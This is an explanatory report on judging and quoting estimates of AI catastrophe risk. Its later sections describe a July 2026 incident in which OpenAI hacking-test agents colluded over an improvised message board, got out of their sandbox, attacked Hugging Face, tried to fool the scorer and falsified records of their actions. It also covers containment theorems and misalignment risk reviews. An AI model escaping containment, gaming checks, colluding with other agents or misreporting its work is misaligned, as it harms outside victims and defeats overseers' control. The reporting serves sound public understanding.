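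An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Deciding which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing comparable cases is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether companies will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

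A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has records of an asteroid ending a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests then show roughly how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. Nothing similar exists for AI, where the unknowns concern technology and politics. Carlsmith organises his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, but each of those probabilities is itself a judgement.

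That leaves personal estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12% after months of argument with the other participants. The written reasons contained speculation rather than models. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Part of each estimate may therefore reflect a general outlook on danger rather than anything about AI.

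A good track record may not show whose estimates of unlikely events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scored better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

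This makes the problem look worse than it has to be, because the imagined forecasters answer different questions and only about one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough to distinguish them. If both answered the same 1,000 questions about one-in-a-million events, the second would expect about ten of the events to happen and would almost certainly see none. Ezra Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes early tests of low-probability forecasting, with questions such as how often lightning kills someone, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. But the main objection stands, because doing well on questions about lightning would not show skill at forecasting extinction.

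Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI, which is a political position. A reporter who isn't arguing for a policy should ask the same questions of someone who puts the risk near zero.

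Tim Harford, an economics columnist at the *Financial Times*, focuses more on what the numbers are for. In September 2026 he listed small talk, attention and reputation among the reasons people make predictions, along with making better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not improve decisions. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. He wonders whether swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one.

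Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and the author of *Prophecy* (2026), told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes. In the book, she writes that estimates of AI risk are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the attention these estimates get is dangerous, since frightened people may hand power to whoever promises safety.

Yet Véliz thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who must use such numbers should use the superforecasters'. The tournament's first results give little support for that preference. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and accuracy had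 almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters did worse on AI, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, while the experts gave 24.6%. These results don't show that the experts' fears are justified, but neither group's reputation is enough yet to settle whose figures are closer to the truth.

### The replies

Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy already rests on guesses. Whether a government lets companies hurry or regulates them, it is guessing at whether the harm will be bearable, without a validated model. Grace would rather hear the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people than depend on the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be deciding. She accepts that the figures are rough, and thinks the right response is often urgent further analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

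Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to choose policies that do some good across a range of possible risk levels, including a negligible one. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that someone still has to say what the range is. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman points out that this is also a forecast, and asks how much the risk would increase.

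Her other argument is that words hide disagreement. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger on the podcast, said that "AI risk is high" might mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%, or 80%. Two people could agree that the risk is high and discover only much later that they disagreed about nearly everything behind that judgment.

Numbers don't always solve this problem. Asked for her p(doom) on a *New York Times* podcast, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%. Karger and the Princeton critics Narayanan and Kapoor all tell this story, because to people who work with small probabilities, 15% for the end of humanity is extraordinarily pessimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor call it about a thousand times higher than anything they would describe as optimism.

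Hickman's best example of a useful number comes from Ukraine. The Metaculus crowd put the probability of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022, and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Headlines over the same weeks described an invasion both as unlikely and as a "distinct possibility". The numbers made it much easier to see that the evidence increasingly pointed to an invasion. But troops were visibly gathering on a border, the question had a deadline, and the forecasters soon found out whether they were right. Without comparable checks, a rise in p(doom) from 10% to 15% may reflect either new evidence or a change of mood.

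*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) reports that calibrated probabilities in weather forecasts, where events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, have improved people's decisions in experiments and increased their trust. Nobody can calibrate an extinction forecast, so a writer shouldn't expect it to deserve the same trust just because it is also a percentage.

The two camps are closer to agreeing on what should accompany a number. Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with an account of its process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing one. Karger concedes that a policymaker can't do much with a "black box number" from strangers on the internet. He says American intelligence agencies once tried crowd forecasts that proved accurate, but decision-makers kept asking for the reasons behind them.

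### One question in two formats

Striking evidence against quoting probabilities of doom comes from people who collect them. Alongside its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X".

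| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 5% here is the public's figure for extinction from any cause. It is unrelated to the 5% median among AI researchers.

The questions differed in both the form of the answer and the list of examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The median answers also ended up close to 1 in 10 million, the figure given for a newborn becoming president. When Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several participants chose the lowest number on the new list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me" rather than a specific probability. If so, their second answers were no more reliable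 than their first.

Examples can also improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to about 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. This is only one anecdote, and the death rate from stings is known, unlike the probability of AI doom.

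None of this directly measures how the format affects experts. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the second question on AI researchers or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. The employee was guessing, and even an effect far smaller than 600,000-fold could make a 5% median negligible.

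Grace gives three reasons to doubt that AI researchers mean something tiny when they say 5%. Someone who really believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere while the ones near 5% were mistakes. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. The last two points are good, but the first is weaker than it looks, because the public sample's median was 5% at first and then 1 in 15 million.

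The wording of a question can change experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which some AI experts were asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed for every forecast. These forecasts were of dates, not extinction, so they show that expert answers depend on the format, but not how much the extinction figures would change.

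No format is known to be best. Some researchers have found that people understand frequencies such as "1 in 10" better than percentages, but in 2009 Susan Joslyn and Rebecca Nichols found the reverse for weather forecasts. A writer should therefore keep the format in which people gave their answers. Changing "5%" to "1 in 20" may affect how readers interpret the estimate, even though the two are mathematically equal.

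### Forecasts made by AI models

On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters. The first four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week, every model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The dashboard shows the median of the four.

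"Catastrophe" again means the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, so none of the launch figures below is a probability of extinction.

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was three times that of LEAP's human experts. Individual models' forecasts for the same event ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from roughly 0.5% to 0.7%, on the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had forecast.

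The institute takes these forecasts seriously because AI models have become very good at forecasting. In July 2026, one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test. Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. They can also run constantly at low cost, so researchers can ask them about dozens of risks and deadlines every week.

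Forecasters can score well on ordinary questions by expecting little to change, but that habit may be wrong for AI risk, where people disagree about whether AI will break with past trends. On the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

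Alexander names two weak spots. The first is conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did markedly worse on these, and many questions about AI policy take that form. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. The second weak spot is AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics before the end of the year, and AI solved one by then.

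The four models are also not fully independent. They come from two companies, probably learned from much of the same text, and can look up published forecasts, including the ones the institute compares them with. By Goldman's reasoning about experts who follow one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters would be.

AIRO's one real advantage, according to Harford, is that it also covers smaller disasters. People can observe whether these happen, and the results might be evidence about the larger risks. The blogger titotal doubts this kind of inference in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. AI has caused too few deaths to fit a trend, and a trend would describe current AI, not the future systems that worry people. Harford's hope is more plausible for cyberattacks than for extinction.

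His column also put AIRO's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 at less than 5%, twelve days after the dashboard launched with a figure of 6%. Both figures may have been correct when published, since the dashboard changes every week. A reporter who quotes it should give the date and round the number, because "0.47%" suggests more precision than four models with differing estimates can provide.

### Words instead of numbers

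Hinton said he had meant 10% to convey "a really serious possibility". In 1951 CIA analysts used almost the same phrase when they wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the work, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but learned that a State Department official had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

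In his 1964 article "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Richards Heuer, another CIA veteran, later asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to common phrases. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but about few of the others. Hickman cites this exercise to argue against vague language.

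American intelligence analysts now use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, their official standard for analysis. Climate scientists use another, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. All three scales give surprising results when applied to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

| Probability | Kent, 1964 | Directive 203 | IPCC |
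|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Probably not (20–40%) | Unlikely (20–45%) | Unlikely (0–33%) |
| 10% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| 0.4% | No term between "impossible" and 2% | No term below 1% | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |

Under two of these scales, 10% would be correctly translated as "Hinton finds it reasonable to call human extinction very unlikely," which would badly misrepresent why he spoke up. The scales describe only how probable an event is, not how bad it would be. They are also coarse at the low end, where most of the dispute takes place. Under Directive 203, forecasts of 6% and 19% would have the same wording.

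The IPCC's more useful idea for this subject is to separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence is how well supported a finding is, based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and it ranges from "very low" to "very high". Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an AI expert might also give a 50% chance of human extinction with hardly any evidence. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors can describe the evidence and agreement without giving a likelihood if the processes behind an outcome are poorly known. Hinton did something similar on *Newsnight* when he accepted 10% and added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. A headline that quotes only the 10% leaves out his statement of confidence.

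Directive 203 also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, and tells analysts not to put both in one sentence because readers might confuse them. Rowe and Beard's review of methods for estimating existential risks recommends adding measures of confidence to the estimates and ranking the estimation methods.

Official definitions of probability words help only if readers follow them, and mostly they don't. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por had volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and state the probability each one conveyed. Their answers were consistently less extreme than the IPCC intended. They put "very likely" below its official minimum of 90% and "very unlikely" above its official maximum of 10%. Their answers also varied widely, partly in line with their opinions about climate change. Giving volunteers the official definitions did not solve the problem,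 but printing the numerical range next to the words in each sentence worked better.

Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and, in 2014, reported much the same pattern everywhere. These studies tested statements about climate, not AI, but there is no obvious reason why the result should be limited to climate. A writer who replaces a forecaster's 1% with "very unlikely" will probably leave many readers with a higher number in mind than the forecaster gave. It is safer to print the number and use words to explain it.

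### What a quoted number needs

**The event.** In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96% to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question's detailed criteria defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they thought it was almost no help in judging whether AI could replace workers, let alone end humanity.

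The Irish Times article that quotes Véliz opens with a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2030, and attributes it to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. This combines Hubinger's number, which covered the period to 2036, with the date in Coxon's posts to make a forecast that neither of them made.

Any assumption behind a probability of doom, such as rapid AI progress or no deliberate slowdown, belongs in the same sentence as the number. If the number isn't conditional on any assumption, it helps to say that it is an overall estimate.

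A reporter can say in a few words how a probability was produced, such as "median of a survey", "personal guess" or "median of four AI models". If someone gives a probability without a method, the reporter can ask for one, and can tell readers if there isn't one.

Roger Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-number forecasts vary widely and are sometimes enormously wrong. His simulations show that the average of such forecasts may never converge, however many experts contribute. Medians are more robust, and on the tournament's resolved questions the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. But a median still needs to be quoted with its range, as the AI researchers' 5% did.

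Here is a number from the 2022 tournament as it might appear in a hurried story:

> Experts say there is a 3% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

And here it is with the missing parts:

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, and the middle half of the AI experts gave between 0.25% and 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records on short-range questions was 0.38%. The participants relied on judgement, since no tested method exists for estimating this risk.

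The second version is about five times as long, which is a real drawback on air or in a headline. When space is short, the most important details to keep are whose estimate it is and that it is a guess. "Anthropic researcher's personal guess: over 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2036" fits in a headline, and Hubinger would have little reason to call it a misquote.

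## What do containment failures and impossibility proofs show?

The severe warnings need much more support than either of two pieces of evidence provides, though coverage of AI often treats them as if they made all this guessing unnecessary. The first is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The second is a correct 2021 proof that no algorithm can perfectly contain a superintelligence.

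### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Each agent, a model working through a long task by itself, got a problem from a test called ExploitGym. It had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Many of the problems were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, and it left off many of the safeguards it uses in public products.

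The agents found a way to leave one another messages. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents shared ways to cheat, divided up the work and reached the internet. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

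The attack didn't even help the agents cheat. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct codes without doing the tasks. Much of the later activity aimed to fool a second check, described in a published paper on ExploitGym, that tests whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### Who noticed

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's August account.

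| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first known note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | After agents cause an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident; its repairs happen to wipe the board |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents set up a new board |
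| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that looks for anomalies in security data. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the first break-in and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly.

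In its first statement, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the models' anomalous activity and Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. Both claims are true, but a reader could easily conclude that the two companies noticed at about the same time. The much franker August account admits that one team had seen warning signs in May and that the people who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents' messages meant.

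### What remains disputed

Some of the disagreements are small. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the breach originated on 7 May, while the company's later timeline begins on 12 May. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarized by Dubach, starts on 9 July, two days before the break-in that Wijk and colleagues describe. These last two accounts may differ only on what counts as the start, since on 9 July agents took over a program on another company's cloud service and later used it as a base.

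The purpose of the attack matters more. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly looking for clues about the automated scorer so they could trick it. Both are cheating, but tricking the scorer is closer to what the severe warnings are about, because it works against the process meant to check the system. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

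Whether the agents intended harm is harder to answer. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent waited until another posted "GO", then proceeded as if someone with authority had approved. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was talking about OpenAI, not the agents, when he said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent".

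The outside investigation could not settle much of this. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded how well the safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They wrote that they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

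They also did not check OpenAI's two most reassuring claims. OpenAI wrote that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and controls.

### A containment failure is not yet a loss of control

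The incident shows that containment at a leading AI company can fail against current models, and that the company may not notice for more than a week. Anthropic also took months to notice one such failure. In July, its staff searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. They missed a fourth case, from January, and found it only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

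In those tests, a configuration mistake had left Claude with internet access, and its instructions described the setting as a simulation. The cases are therefore better evidence that developers overlook breaches than that models can defeat containment. According to a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic first told Congress that the cases reflected the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but later backed away from that explanation.

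Loss of control would take more than this. Hugging Face cut the agents off. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and restricted access to the research model, and its account mentions no resistance from the agents. A photo caption in Forlini's (2026) *Fortune* article on the findings said the agents had escaped OpenAI's "control". That is acceptable in ordinary English, but a reader who has just heard about the September warnings may think the loss of control was permanent.

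Paul Christiano sees the incident as more serious. According to the introduction to his lectures in Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he thinks the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences it lists are that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, and much of the dispute is about whether they would disappear in more capable systems. Christiano thinks a group of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. The incident provides almost no evidence about whether such an attempt would lead to human extinction.

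The same facts can both support and challenge the "normal technology" view. If OpenAI is right about its monitoring, an ordinary safeguard would have caught the agents early. But the company already had that safeguard and had not switched it on, and it restarted the tests within days of an outage that agents had caused. That fits badly with the view's expectation that organisations will be slow to trust unproven systems where mistakes are dangerous.

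### How much should the incident change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a credence in light of evidence. It works with odds, so a credence of 10% is written as odds of 1 to 9.

new odds = old odds × P(incident, if the severe view is right) ÷ P(incident, if the severe view is wrong)

Suppose two readers agree that the incident was three times as likely if the severe view is right as if it is wrong. The first reader initially gave the severe view a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 3 makes the odds 3 to 99, or about 3%. The second reader started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25%. Neither made a mistake, and they agreed about the strength of the evidence, but the gap between them grew from 9 percentage points to about 22.

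| Credence before | After evidence equally likely either way | After evidence 3 times likelier if the severe view is right | After evidence 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

More evidence would eventually bring the two readers to agree, but it might take a lot. Two pieces of this strength would bring the second reader to 50%, and the first would need five to pass 50%. The pieces have to be independent, as with Goldman's experts, but OpenAI's account, the METR and Redwood investigation and Christiano's lectures all concern the same week in July.

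The ratio of 3 is invented, and the main dispute is over what it should be. One argument for a high ratio is that agents began collecting access and credentials that were useful to the group but not needed for their own tasks, which is the sort of behaviour the severe view predicts. The argument for a low ratio is that OpenAI gave persistent hacking agents impossible problems and few safeguards, so a breakout was likely whichever view is right. OpenAI points out that AI systems have cheated on their tasks for at least a decade, and cites a boat-racing program that kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race.

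The answer also depends on how precisely someone describes the evidence. "An AI agent got out of a test" was likely whichever view is right, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. "Hundreds of agents cooperated to attack an outside company, and their developer took eight days to notice" would have surprised a sceptic more.

What OpenAI did after the breach is also evidence. The company paused some of its training and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. A reader who thinks early scares make developers careful could count this against the severe view, and so change their view less overall than the breach alone would justify.

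### What the containment theorem proves

A theorem seems to offer certainty about systems that nobody has built yet. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base theirs on a result by Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can take every possible program and input and always determine correctly whether the program will finish or run forever. This is known as the halting problem. The argument about AI then goes as follows:

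1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker. For any program and any input, it eventually gives a correct answer to the question of whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless, isolated program and write a new one that first runs the old program and then, if the old program ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if the old one finishes. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether the old one finishes.
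4. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, take input as complex as the world, and do at least one harmful thing. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that always got this right would need the perfect checker, so it can't exist either.

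This definition is very demanding because the strategy has to handle every program and input without error. It also fails if it blocks too much, so sealing the machine in a room forever does not count, even if that might be safe. Turing machines have unlimited memory, which no real computer has. The proof does not depend on intelligence, so the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can perfectly contain a laptop, which can also run any program if it has enough memory.

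Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day with no proof of safety, and that researchers deal with other unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers. At best, they write, a harm checker could have an error rate as small as anyone likes but never zero. They doubt that the confidence people have in their phones would be justified for a superintelligence, but concede that the theory of computation can't settle that.

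The theorem's qualifications were easy to lose. The abstract of the first version, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), called "such containment" impossible in principle. The published abstract narrowed this to "total containment", but the title stayed the same. The researchers' own institutions then promoted the result. The Max Planck Society headed its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, although the text, which Neuroscience News reprinted, later said accurately that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, from IMDEA Networks, a co-author's institute, used the words "fundamentally impossible". The trade site ProcessOnline's headline, *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021), added only the word "research". Journalists who overstated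 the theorem were mostly repeating what scientists' press offices had told them.

### Does safety need a perfect checker?

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the mathematics but draws a more hopeful conclusion. No method can judge every possible program, but engineers can build a particular one along with a proof that it behaves as intended. The paper suggests assembling systems from parts with proven properties and forcing those systems to stop after a set number of steps. A second program could check each output and replace any bad one with something harmless. It would only have to judge what the system had produced, not predict everything the system might do.

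But somebody has to specify what counts as a bad output, and Melo and colleagues agree that this is the main difficulty. They also warn that running a model in a loop, as agents do, can undo the guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected that programs simple enough to verify would be too limited for what people want from a superintelligence, such as stopping epidemics. So the remaining disagreement is about whether engineers can build a system that is restricted enough to check and still capable enough to be useful.

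One example in the 2021 paper now favours the hopeful side. The "busy beaver" problem is to find which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops, and no algorithm can solve it for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to show how hard such questions are even for tiny programs, and mentioned about 40 five-state machines that nobody had resolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. A problem with no general solution can therefore still have solvable cases, though a superintelligence would be far larger than a five-state machine.

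The theorem should hardly change how likely anyone thinks catastrophe is, because it would be just as true if AI turned out to be harmless. In Bayes' rule, that means a likelihood ratio of 1. The exception is someone whose optimism depended on a perfect checker. The July breach doesn't illustrate the theorem. It happened because of software flaws, missing monitoring and a warning that did not reach the right people, all of which OpenAI could have fixed without solving the halting problem.

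### Low risk, weak assurance

If nobody can guarantee zero risk, the practical question is how large a particular system's risk is and how anyone knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to answer this for the company's own models. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, based partly on the claims that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities and that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. That rating was up from "very low" in February, as ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reported.

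In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR states that the company removed nothing and that no conclusion changed.

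"Outside experts agree Anthropic's AI is low-risk" and "Outside experts find Anthropic can't rule out misalignment" would both be defensible headlines for this review, but each would mislead on its own. Mowshowitz covered both points in one heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The story should also give the reason for the verdict. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, every gain in capability weakens the reassurance, whereas a verdict based on good safeguards might still hold for the next model.

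A second review two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reached a similarly mixed conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive non-public data this time, so a lack of access alone does not explain its doubts.

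## How do balance, consensus statements and visible disagreement affect readers?

Quoting one expert on each side of a question makes readers think experts are more divided than they are, even if the story also gives the exact split. A statement that experts agree has the opposite effect, though it changes readers' beliefs about the experts far more than their beliefs about the subject. Most of the evidence comes from climate change and other topics where researchers know how many experts agree. A few experiments on AI risk have tested headlines, arguments and slogans, but apparently none has shown readers how widely the experts differ.

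### Two experts side by side

Worry about false balance took hold after Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied how four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They looked at 636 articles, as Space Daily reported. Just over half of the relevant ones gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural causes of the warming, at a time when climate scientists broadly agreed that people were contributing.

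They also examined how newspapers covered what to do about warming. According to ScienceBlog, 78% of articles were "balanced", in that they offered courses of action ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that newspapers had a false-balance problem but objected that the study confused scientific findings with judgments about what people should do. The objection is fair because scientists can agree on a cause without having special authority over the remedy. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Most AI researchers want safety research to have a higher priority, but they are split on the pace of progress, so a story that gives both views on the pace is not falsely balanced.

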